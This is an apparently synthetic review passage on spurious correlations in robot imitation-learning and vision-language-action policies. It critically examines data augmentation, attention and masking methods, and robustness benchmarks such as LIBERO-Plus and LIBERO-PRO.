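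### Changing the images

Most developers don't have time to film every object from every camera, and they have too few demonstrations to discard many. They can instead alter their existing images and keep the recorded actions. Tong and colleagues used a generative model to repaint whole videos with new backgrounds and lighting. The model preserved the outlines in the original video, so the robot's recorded movements still matched the images, and it kept the camera views consistent with one another. The table compares policies trained on real videos alone with policies trained on a mixture of real and synthetic videos.

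| Test conditions | π0, picking up a toy | π0, folding clothes | Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40% → 70% | 60% → 80% | 55% → 70% |
| New lighting | 35% → 70% | 50% → 80% | 0% → 75% |
| New distractor objects | 30% → 65% | 45% → 75% | 0% → 70% |
| New background | 5% → 85% | 10% → 85% | 0% → 85% |
| New table texture | 5% → 85% | 10% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

*Success rates on a real robot without and with synthetic videos, from 20 attempts each.*

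The gains with new backgrounds and textures are very large. But success also rose by 15 to 30 points in familiar conditions, where a shortcut that worked in training should still have worked, so the synthetic videos probably also helped in some other way, perhaps by making the policy less likely to memorise details of its 200 real recordings. When π0 picked up the toy, its success rose by 30 points in familiar conditions and by 35 points under new lighting. This general improvement could therefore account for most of π0's gain under new lighting, but not for its gain of 80 points with new backgrounds.

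Tong and colleagues also found that more synthetic data was not always better. They measured how far π0's predicted actions were from the recorded ones when the scene looked different. The error fell from 0.0700 with no synthetic videos to 0.0010 with one for each real video. It rose to 0.0242 with three, then fell to 0.0015 with four. They interpret the rise as a point where synthetic data starts to destabilise training, but there is only one result per ratio, so a single unlucky training run could also have caused it.

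The proposed method chooses the ratio before training, using a statistic computed from the images' features. The statistic correctly ranked three to one lowest, but it ranked five to one above four to one, even though the policy trained at five to one did worse. The real-robot tests compared the chosen mixture only with real data, so they show that the synthetic videos helped, but not whether this way of choosing the ratio did.

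Simpler alterations can also have a large effect. *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a compact policy on images with random changes, such as different brightness, contrast and colour, or simulated fog, then trained it again without these changes, keeping everything else the same.

| Test | With altered images | Without | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
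| LIBERO-Plus, changed conditions | 79.5% | 66.5% | 13.0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, familiar conditions | 85.6% | 83.2% | 2.4 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 33.1% | 18.0% | 15.1 |

*Differences use unrounded success rates.*

LIBERO-Plus varies seven aspects of LIBERO's tasks, including viewpoint, lighting and image noise. The randomised RoboTwin scenes add clutter, distractors and new textures. On both benchmarks, altering the training images helped five to six times as much in changed conditions as in familiar ones, so most of the benefit was robustness to the changes rather than general skill.

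This does not necessarily mean that the alterations broke a correlation. The lighting may have been nearly constant in training, like a wall that was white in every demonstration. Random changes in brightness would then teach the policy how to respond to different lighting. The alterations also resemble some of the tests, so a policy may do well partly because it has seen similar conditions during training.

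Another comparison in the same study shows how much such similarity can matter. After training only on clean scenes, the smallest version of the policy succeeded in 33.9% of randomised RoboTwin scenes. With about ten times as much data, including randomised scenes, it succeeded in 89.4%. Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator, went from 1.9% to 91.8%. Both policies did much better, but their training now included randomised scenes, so such scenes were no longer new to them.

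### Does lower dependence explain the gains?

More varied training data can help a policy by reducing its dependence on a nuisance feature or by showing it conditions closer to those of the test. Reduced dependence should also help when the feature takes values that the new data do not include, but exposure to closer conditions may not. Telling these effects apart requires measuring the policy's dependence on the feature before and after the data change, which few studies do.

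Xing and colleagues' shortcut score comes closest. When they added the third object, the score fell from 0.60 to 0 while success rose by 55 points, which is what we would expect if the shortcut had caused most of the failures. But both measures come from the same attempts, and an attempt in which the robot clearly goes for the wrong bag cannot also be a success, so the two would tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause. In another experiment, they swapped pictures of a banana and a watermelon between training scenes, and the score fell from 0.8 to 0.25. They did not report success rates for that experiment, so we cannot tell how much the swap helped the robot to complete the task.

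Tong and colleagues define dependence mathematically but report only success rates and errors in predicted actions. Clémente and colleagues report success rates, as do Agia and colleagues, who also report which demonstrations their method removed. None of these studies measured dependence before and after changing the data.

This would be fairly easy to measure with the two bags. An experimenter could leave the bags and the instruction unchanged, give π0 the picture from each camera in turn, and measure the difference between the movements it outputs. Doing this after training with and without the third object would show how much the object had reduced π0's dependence on the viewpoint, without the robot having to attempt the task. Testing a third camera position, absent from all the training data, would help show whether that dependence had fallen in general or only for those two cameras.

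## Does making a policy use causal features help in new environments?

A policy trained on changed data still has to learn which features matter. Other methods keep the recorded scenes and change how the policy learns or acts, so that it relies more on the features that determine the right action. Policies that use these methods usually succeed more often in new conditions, by more than 50 percentage points in two studies. But the methods also tend to give the policy extra information or make it easier to train, which could raise success in familiar conditions too.

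### Asking people what matters

In Dai and colleagues' cup-and-bowl example, the demonstrations do not determine whether the robot should follow the cup or the bowl. Their method, CIVIL, gets the missing information from the teacher. Before the demonstrations, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, and a camera records the markers' positions. The teacher also describes the task while steering the arm, for example by saying "pick up the cup", and a vision model finds the named objects in the images.

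Training then has two stages. In the first, the software blacks out everything outside boxes around the marked or named objects, and the policy learns from these masked images. Some of its internal features must also reproduce the positions of the markers. In the second stage, another encoder learns to compute the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

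The second stage can bring the original ambiguity back. If the bowl is always 20 cm to the left of the cup, an encoder that receives the whole image can compute the cup's position just as well from the bowl. Optional "play data" can prevent this. These are images of rearranged scenes, with the positions of the relevant objects but no demonstrated actions. Play data are easier to collect than demonstrations, but they also add new scenes, so some of CIVIL's benefit may come from more diverse data.

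This makes the simulated tests harder to interpret. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was on the left or right of the table in every demonstration but could also be in the middle during testing. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, the play data came from randomly arranged scenes, so CIVIL's encoder had probably been trained on images of the block in the middle, labelled with its position. In another task, the robot had to open a drawer or move a sliding door depending on whether a light was on. This task had no play data, and plain behaviour cloning did well. Dai and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for CIVIL over the four other methods, but not over behaviour cloning.

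CIVIL was also tested on a real arm, with correlations that held in training but not in testing. For instance, in training a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press. CIVIL did better than two other methods on all four tasks, but neither was plain behaviour cloning. One succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because it often lost track of objects once the gripper touched them.

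A study with ten volunteers did compare CIVIL with behaviour cloning, on a task where the robot had to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each method trained on seven minutes' worth of the volunteers' teaching. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of attempts and behaviour cloning in about 40%, although CIVIL had slightly fewer demonstrations (13 against 15). The machine's position varied but the cup always started in the same place, yet the robot failed to pick up the cup in 48% of the tests with behaviour cloning and 15% with CIVIL. Random clutter on the table may have interfered with the cloned policy. But Dai and colleagues also suggest that the marker positions made CIVIL's movements more precise, which would help even if no shortcut existed.

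Compressing an image into a few features can help for another reason. Dai and colleagues argue that the number of demonstrations a linear policy needs grows exponentially with its number of input features, *d*. Their assumptions actually imply a slower increase. With *N* examples and noise of variance σ² in the demonstrated actions, the average squared error from estimating the weights is about

σ²d / N,

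so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to *d*. Cutting 500 features to 50 would still reduce it to about a tenth, whether or not the discarded features correlated with the right action.

Marking objects takes some effort, but people look at what they are doing anyway. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator. Their method turns the gaze points from neighbouring moments into a map *g*, which is bright where the person looked. It makes a second map, *m*, from the strength of the activity in the last convolutional layer of the policy's image encoder. Training then minimises

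behaviour cloning loss + λ·(average squared difference between m and g),

where λ sets the weight of the gaze term. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

The researchers tested the method on 15 games, with and without de Haan and colleagues' trick of displaying the previous action on the screen. On average, it scored 13.0% higher than behaviour cloning in the normal games and 27.1% higher in the altered ones. Going by their scores for each game, displaying the previous action lowered behaviour cloning's score by about 30% on average and the gaze method's by about 22%, so the gaze data prevented roughly a quarter of the loss.

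Knowing where people look is not enough by itself to make a policy generalise much better. An earlier method in the same comparison made two versions of each image, one with the regions people had looked at blurred and one with everything else blurred. It then trained the network to represent the original image more like the second version than the first. This method improved on behaviour cloning by only 1.3% in the normal games and 0.6% in the altered ones, even though it seems closer to the invariance condition.

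Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show that their driving policy's activity map highlights cyclists and other cars more clearly than a behaviour-cloning policy's does. But their training directly encourages such maps, and an activity map does not show which features affect the policy's actions. Training with gaze maps from the wrong moments would be a useful control, because it would keep the extra loss but remove most of the information about what matters in the scene.

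### Learned masks and supervised attention

De Haan and colleagues trained a policy with random sets of inputs switched off, then used trial runs to choose which inputs to keep. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence of movements at a time. The resulting policy, Causal-ACT, switches 153,600 image features on and off, rather than a few separate variables.

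Their test used a simulated two-armed ALOHA robot, which had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration. When the researchers removed these six cubes for the test, the ACT policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. Because the cubes had never varied, training did not determine how the policy should respond to their absence.

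| Policy | Success without the six cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, features chosen by trial runs | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, features chosen at random | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, all features switched on | 2% |
| ACT, trained with one to six cubes of varying colour and position | 91% |
| ACT, trained with always six such cubes | 34% |

*Averages over three trained policies with 50 attempts each.*

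The version with randomly chosen features scored 25 points higher than ACT, while Causal-ACT scored 59 points higher, so almost half of the gain did not require finding the causal features. Switching features off at random during training is similar to dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, which may explain this part of the gain. The version with every feature switched on probably failed because the network had never been trained with all of them on.

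The other 34 points came from choosing the features, but it is unclear why this helped. Chen and colleagues used 50 trial runs to estimate one weight for each of the 153,600 features, which is far too few to tell which individual features matter. They also do not say whether the six cubes were present in these runs. If they were, a policy that relied on the cubes would have earned as much reward as one that ignored them. If they were absent, the method used data from the new environment, and ACT did not.

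Chen and colleagues also argue that features need not each correspond to a separate object. They prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes, but not that switching features on and off can isolate those causes. If a single feature mixes information about the red cube and its neighbours, the method must keep both or discard both.

Researchers can also specify what parts of the network should do. *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds three kinds of attention head, a component that takes in information from selected parts of the input, to π0. The object head is trained to attend to the object to grasp or the destination. The skill head is trained to recognise the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing. The depth head has no extra loss, but it can only use features from a separate network that estimates distances. The new heads have no effect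 on the actions at the start of training, which preserves what π0 has already learned.

They trained the policy on standard LIBERO demonstrations and tested it on LIBERO-Plus.

| What changed | π0 | Object head | Skill head | Depth head | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62.3 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 73.7 |
| Robot's starting position | 39.8 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 43.9 | 51.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 63.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
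| Lighting | 86.0 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 94.6 |
| Background | 82.8 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| Image noise | 82.4 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Arrangement of objects | 69.6 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 79.9 |
| Overall | 68.2 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 75.4 |

*Success rates in per cent.*

With new backgrounds, the object head raised the success rate by 4.1 points, while the other two heads made almost no difference. We would expect this if attending to the right objects made the policy less dependent on the background. But in most other conditions the skill and depth heads also helped, although neither trains the policy to ignore irrelevant parts of the image. Overall, the object head added 5.2 points, the skill head 4.3 and the depth head 3.5. Much of the improvement may therefore come from representing the task and the scene's geometry better.

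Jia and colleagues also varied the quality of each head and tested the policies on new arrangements of objects. As the share of the object head's attention that fell on the right regions rose from 25% to 100%, success rose from 61.3% to 74.6%. But the original π0 had 26.5% of its attention on those regions and succeeded 69.6% of the time, so the share of attention is a poor way to compare policies. For the depth head, success rose from 15.6% to 76.7% as real depth features replaced random noise. Most of that increase came from removing the noise, since π0 did much better than 15.6% without any depth head.

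One ablation tests whether any additional supervision would have worked equally well. The policy did worse when the researchers applied all the objectives to the same heads instead of separate ones. How the network uses the supervision therefore matters, but the comparison does not show whether separate heads make the policy less dependent on nuisance features.

### Comparing actions with and without an input

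Another approach is to alter an input while the robot is working and use the policy's response to correct its action. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this without further training. A person or a detection model marks the relevant object in the first image. At every step, the software hides the object in a copy of the current image and runs the policy on both versions. It then favours actions that are more probable when the object is visible.

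In the common form of contrastive decoding, the new probability of an action *a* is proportional to

P(a | original) · [P(a | original) / P(a | object hidden)]^α,

where a larger α means a stronger correction. Suppose a policy reaches for the cup with a probability of 45% and for the bowl with a probability of 55%. When the software hides the cup, these become 10% and 90%. With α = 1, the scores are 0.45²/0.10 = 2.03 for the cup and 0.55²/0.90 = 0.34 for the bowl, so the robot now reaches for the cup 86% of the time.

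If hiding the cup had not changed the probabilities, the fraction in brackets would be 1 and the correction would have no effect. The method can therefore strengthen a policy's dependence on the right object only if the policy already depends on it to some degree.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA, π0 and Octo, another pretrained robot policy. For π0, they report improvements of 8.9% in simulation and 108% on a real robot. The second figure must be relative to the original success rate, so success slightly more than doubled, which could be an increase from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 83%. The simulated tests in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, cover nine tasks with 300 attempts for each result. Better training cannot explain these gains, because the network's weights stay the same. However, the robot receives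 extra information about which object matters, and needs it throughout the task.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, hide the instruction instead. They are concerned that VLAs often ignore the instruction and act on the scene alone, for example by grasping the most prominent object. Their policy, based on π0.5, produces an action by adjusting random noise over a series of steps. At each step, it computes one adjustment with the instruction and another without it, then amplifies the part of the first that is perpendicular to the second.

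For example, suppose the adjustment is (3, 2) with the instruction and (4, 0) without it. The part of (3, 2) that points in the same direction as (4, 0) is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 2) at right angles. The method adds twice this remainder to the original adjustment:

(3, 2) + 2·(0, 2) = (3, 6).

The instruction now has more influence on the direction of the movement. The part of the movement that the scene alone would suggest, (3, 0), remains, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the method as eradicating visual bias. That part may be useful, because the position of the cup is both visual information and a causal feature. Separating the effect of the instruction from that of the image is therefore not the same as separating causal features from nuisances.

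The method also changes the network's internal features. It finds directions in which the features vary more without the instruction than with it, and reduces the features by 15% along those directions. On standard LIBERO tasks, this change alone raised success from 97.0% to 97.5%. Correcting the actions alone raised it to 98.0%, and doing both raised it to 98.5%. The success rate for each group of tasks is a whole-number percentage, which suggests 100 attempts per group. If so, the full method gained six successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance. These tasks also use familiar conditions, so the results don't show which component would help in new ones.

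The results on a real robot are much more striking. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained policies on about 400 demonstrations of four tasks and tested each task 100 times in both familiar and changed conditions. In the changed conditions, which included new tablecloths, similar-looking distractors and reworded instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 23.5% of trials and CofactVLA in 75.8%. On one task, moving a tennis ball between plates, π0.5 went from 100% in the familiar scene to 0% in the changed one. The changed scene had new plates as well as a blue checked tablecloth, and the instruction identified the plates by colour, so the failures may not have come from the background alone.

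### Training the policy to respond correctly to changes

A policy should meet the invariance condition but still respond when the target moves. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train for both directly in *What to Ignore, What to React*. Their method, PAIR-VLA, adds two terms to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and leaves the reward for completing the task unchanged.

At each step in simulation, the method creates two altered versions of the current image. One removes the distractors and changes the background. The other moves or rotates the target object. Using the KL divergence to measure the difference between action distributions, the method minimises

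PPO loss + α·KL(original, new background) − β·min(c, KL(original, target moved)).

The first added term, for invariance, penalises the policy if a new background changes its actions. The second, for sensitivity, rewards the policy for changing its actions when the target moves, up to a limit *c*.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a task where a robot arm puts an object on a plate. The table shows results for π0.5 in conditions that did not occur in training.

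| Training | Table texture | Lighting | Target position and angle | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| With invariance | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| With sensitivity | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

*Success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs with 128 attempts each.*

With OpenVLA, using both terms raised the average from 77.9% to 87.0%. The invariance term produced most of the gain for π0.5. It also helped under new lighting, even though the altered images did not deliberately vary the lighting, so the policy seems to have learned more than how to handle particular backgrounds.

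The sensitivity term did little alone and slightly lowered success when the target's position was new. One possible reason is that it favours any change in the action, whether or not it is the right one. If the target moves left, a policy can satisfy the term by reaching further right. The policy can learn the correct direction only from the reward for completing the task.

The invariance term trains the policy on additional images with altered backgrounds, and these ablations do not rule out that the added variety alone helps. Training a policy with ordinary PPO on the same images would isolate the effect of penalising the policy for acting differently when the background changes. The invariance term also raised success by 11.5 points when the target's position and angle were new, although a policy does not learn how to reach a new position by ignoring the background. Less distraction may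 have made the target easier to locate, or the term may have improved training in general. Training was also faster in a familiar scene, where OpenVLA reached 90% success after about 80 steps with both terms, compared with about 240 for ordinary PPO.

### Withholding an input

The most direct way to stop a policy from depending on an input is to remove that input, as with the masked dashboard in the brake light example. Proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints, is a more difficult case. If the object is in a similar place in every demonstration, the joint readings may be enough to predict the next movement, and the policy can learn to replay a familiar path instead of locating the object.

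Suppose someone raises the table by 10 cm after training. Once the gripper is also 10 cm higher, a camera on the robot's wrist records the same picture as before, and the right movement relative to the gripper is the same. But the joint readings differ from those in training. A policy that uses only the image and outputs relative movements could therefore still work, while one that also uses the joint readings might fail.

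The arm's position, unlike the brake light, helps determine the right action, so removing the readings is safe only if the cameras show everything the policy needs to know about the arm, such as how far the gripper is from the cup. If the actions are target joint angles instead of relative movements, the policy also needs to work out the current angles from the images.

Methods that act only on image features do not remove a policy's dependence on joint readings. Causal-ACT, for example, can switch off any image feature but always receives the joint readings. In Jia and colleagues' tests, π0 performed worst when the robot started from a new position. Over-reliance on joint readings could explain this, but some starting positions may make the tasks harder. Training the same policy with and without the readings would separate these explanations.

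### Do the gains appear only in new environments?

As with changes to the training data, a method that works by removing shortcuts should help most in new conditions. The table gives two measures of improvement because a policy that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

| Method and conditions | Success without → with the method | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
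|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-ACT, familiar | 89% → 96% | 7 | 64% |
| Causal-ACT, extra cubes removed | 23% → 82% | 59 | 77% |
| CofactVLA, familiar | 71.0% → 90.8% | 19.8 | 68% |
| CofactVLA, changed scenes and instructions | 23.5% → 75.8% | 52.3 | 68% |
| GuidedVLA, familiar | 55.8% → 75.8% | 20.0 | 45% |
| GuidedVLA, added distractors | 44.2% → 67.5% | 23.3 | 42% |
| GuidedVLA, new lighting | 57.5% → 79.2% | 21.7 | 51% |
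| PAIR-VLA, familiar camera angles | 71.0% → 70.4% | −0.6 | −2% |
| PAIR-VLA, camera 4° beyond the training range | 27.9% → 38.3% | 10.4 | 14% |
| PAIR-VLA, camera 8° beyond the training range | 20.6% → 32.9% | 12.3 | 15% |

*The CofactVLA and GuidedVLA results come from real robots, the others from simulation.*

GuidedVLA helped about as much in familiar scenes as in new ones. Its base policy did slightly better under new lighting than in the familiar scene, so there was no drop in success to correct. In simulated driving, the gaze method also helped about equally in both settings, improving on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on new routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. These results are stronger evidence that the methods improve policies overall than that they specifically correct reliance on shortcuts.

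CofactVLA gained many more points in new conditions than in familiar ones, but it removed about 68% of the failures in both, so whether it helped more in new conditions depends on the measure. The tennis ball task is clearer evidence of a problem specific to the new conditions, because π0.5 never failed in the familiar scene. Causal-ACT also gained far more points in the new scene, but its results depend on the unexplained trial runs.

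PAIR-VLA's camera test is the cleanest comparison. For this test, Peng and colleagues used images of the same scene from different angles in the invariance term. The policies with and without the added terms were equally good at familiar angles, but the one with the terms was better at new angles, so general skill does not explain the difference. The gain was modest, and the policy with the added terms still failed in more than 60% of attempts at the new angles.

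Weak baselines can also make a method look better than it is. On LIBERO-Plus, Zhang, Wu and colleagues compare CofactVLA's 69.1% with 53.6% for π0, but they give no figure for π0.5, the model CofactVLA is based on. Jia and colleagues report 68.2% for π0 on the same benchmark, a difference of 14.6 points, which is twice GuidedVLA's improvement over π0. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, varying the number of cubes in the demonstrations worked better than Causal-ACT, although it required new demonstrations.

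Success rates also do not show whether a method made a policy depend less on nuisance features. Jia and colleagues report that attention on the relevant objects rose from 8.1% to 84.0% by a stricter measure, but their training directly encourages this, and attention does not reliably show what affects the policy's actions. Peng and colleagues could measure dependence more easily, because their invariance term already compares a policy's actions before and after the background changes. They could make the same comparison on backgrounds not used in training, for policies trained with and without the term. They could then check whether the policies whose actions changed least also succeeded most often in those scenes.

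## Why can a policy that ignores nuisance features still fail in a new environment?

A policy that always repeats one memorised movement satisfies the invariance condition but fails when someone moves the cup or asks for the bowl. NMR would not reveal the problem, because every image region would score zero, leaving no highest-scoring regions to examine.

Real policies sometimes repeat a learned movement even when the object they need is missing. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a modified version of the LIBERO benchmark, a robot that had learned to pick up salad dressing still made the grasping movement after the salad dressing was removed.

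### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025; later version at CVPR 2026) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away or to a different side of the scene, changed the arm's starting position, blurred the images, and altered the lighting and textures. They also added distractors or moved the target object, and had a language model reword the instructions, so that "plate" could become "the flat surface used for holding food".

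| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | Average drop for all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | – |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 62 |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 40 |
| Arrangement of objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 30 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 30 |
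| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 25 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 23 |

*Success rates in per cent. The last column is in percentage points.*

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when the background changed but 59.9 when the arm started in a new position. The arm's position is a causal feature, and a policy can ignore the background without having learned how to reach an object from a new starting position.

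The camera results show that ignoring a nuisance can be difficult. If the cup appears 50 pixels further left, either the cup or the camera may have moved. The policy has to account for the shift if the cup moved and discount it if the camera did, so it needs to infer the geometry of the scene. A camera on the robot's wrist helped in Fei and colleagues' tests because they moved only the outside camera. With new camera positions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it.

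Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. These varied the camera but not the arm's starting position. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

A policy that copes with each nuisance separately may still fail when several change at once, as they usually do in a new kitchen. If two changes each left a policy with 80% of its original success rate, we might expect both together to leave it with 64%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that the combined result was consistently worse than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

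The best policies have since improved a lot. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its policy, trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, and 85.7% for π0.5. Its policy succeeded in 96.2% of tests with new starting positions, compared with 6.6% for the original π0. But most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus keep the task and the target's position the same, so a high score is only weak evidence that a policy can choose a different action when the task requires one.

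### When the instruction changes

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the right action, so a policy could do well on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus either by understanding language well or by ignoring it. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% success on these instructions for a policy called ABot-M0, but warns that the result does not show that the policy understands all the rewordings.

Fei and colleagues used two further tests to separate these explanations. First, they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's Object tasks and dropped significantly only on the Long tasks, which have several steps. Then they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object.

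A policy can complete many LIBERO tasks without using the instruction. In three of the four task groups, the scene usually reveals which task to do. In the fourth, called Goal, ten tasks share one scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still completed 47.8% of the Spatial tasks, 56.2% of the Object tasks and 72.8% of the Long tasks, but only 10.8% of the Goal tasks, about what a policy would achieve by picking one of the ten at random.

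Robot data also vary much less in language than in images. As *APT* (2026) points out, all the images and actions in a demonstration share a single instruction. A network that starts with no knowledge of actions can therefore learn to predict most movements from the images alone.

The failure to switch objects also occurs in newer policies and on real robots. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test on real robots, asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and the original one in 80.8%, while GR00T N1.7 went for the requested object in 4.2% and the original one in 94.2%. Two policies that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, did no better in simulation, going for the requested object in less than 2% of trials, so learning how scenes change over time did not solve the problem.

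The LIBERO-Gen benchmark, introduced at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests for both kinds of error. The paper, *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, evaluates policies in familiar conditions, in new combinations of familiar elements, and in new domains. It finds that policies with high scores on standard benchmarks show "spurious invariance" to changes of meaning, yet fail after trivial changes to the scene. Their actions stay the same when a causal feature changes, but change when a nuisance feature does. π0.5 did best, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations. The paper attributes the failures mainly to unstable perception and a breakdown in linking what the policy perceives to the right action.

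### Following the wrong object

Chen, Hou and colleagues (*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, 2026) separated changes that leave the right action the same from changes that require a new one. They used LIBERO-PRO after correcting an error in its released code. In tests with changed instructions, the code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task. A policy tested with that code can therefore appear to ignore language when it never received the new instruction.

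| Test | Does the right action change? | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | – | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | No | 96% | 92% |
| New object appearance | Usually not | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | Yes | 27% | 1% |
| New task | Yes | 26% | 20% |

*Average success over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with the corrected instructions.*

The new tasks were feasible. On the Object tasks, a simple program that knew the objects' true positions succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. π0.5 succeeds about 85% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, but about 26% of the time on tests that require a different action.

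To find out what the policy did instead, Chen, Hou and colleagues watched 381 runs of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of runs, the robot followed the original task, another task from training or a mixture of the two. In 27%, it did roughly what the new situation required, and in 4% it made no coherent movement. The share that followed familiar behaviour rises to 87% without the two groups of runs in which a familiar movement could still be right.

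The robot was using vision to guide its movements, not simply replaying them. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 runs. But it chose the object by its approximate place in the scene instead of by its name. When the researchers put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object by 10 cm, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine runs.

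The instruction also affected what the robot did, but often in the wrong way. When several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once, the robot carried out another task from its training in 21 of 30 runs. A change in the robot's actions alone therefore does not show that the policy understood the new instruction. The same problem limits methods that reward any response to a moved target, and methods like CofactVLA that amplify the instruction's influence.

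Chen, Hou and colleagues found the same pattern on a real robot arm. With 400 demonstrations in a single layout, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 tests with reworded instructions but only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions. Splitting the same number of demonstrations among four layouts raised success in new positions to 30 of 40. Including matched demonstrations from different layouts in the same training step raised it to 35 of 40. Tests with reworded instructions alone would have shown almost none of this difference.

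### Reaching the right object and still failing

A policy can also choose the right object but fail to pick it up, for example if a cup is lying on its side and no demonstration included a sideways grasp.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested policies on 50 simulated tasks with new objects, more complicated instructions or distractors. They counted a policy's intention as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any time, and separately recorded whether the policy grasped that object and whether it completed the task.

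| Policy | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, without earlier robot training | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, with earlier robot training | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

*Averages over all categories of task. Both versions of π0 trained on BridgeV2, a collection of real robot demonstrations.*

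For the best policy, about 75% of the attempts that reached the right object led to a grasp, and about 73% of the grasps led to success. Failures at these two steps together lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points, compared with 10 or 11 for failures to reach the object. Fang and colleagues conclude that VLAs often plan the right action but cannot carry it out reliably.

However, coming close to the right object is an easy test of understanding when the table holds only that object and its destination. With distractors and an indirect description, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, the same policy reached the right object in only 55.0% of attempts. The gap between reaching the object and completing the task also existed in the original tasks, where this policy always reached the right object but completed only 68.1% of tasks. Much of the gap therefore comes from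 the policy's limited skill in general rather than from the new conditions.

Changing only the destination, for example from a plate to a keyboard, changed the rate of successful grasps by up to 40% in some cases. Picking up the carrot should require the same movement each time, so a missing movement does not explain all of the failures. The destination matters for the task as a whole but is a nuisance during the grasp. NMR would overlook this dependence because it counts the destination as a relevant object throughout.

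Rewording the instructions had a similar effect. After training on varied instructions, one version of π0 reached the right object just as often when the instructions used new verbs (98.6%), but its success rate fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. The scene and the required movement were unchanged, so the new wording must have interfered with how the robot moved.

Evidence that a policy lacks a movement it needs is clearer when the object's position is new. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that uses a separate planner to turn free-form instructions into standard commands, so reworded instructions never reach the part that controls the arm. That part still had trouble adapting its movements to object positions outside its training data.

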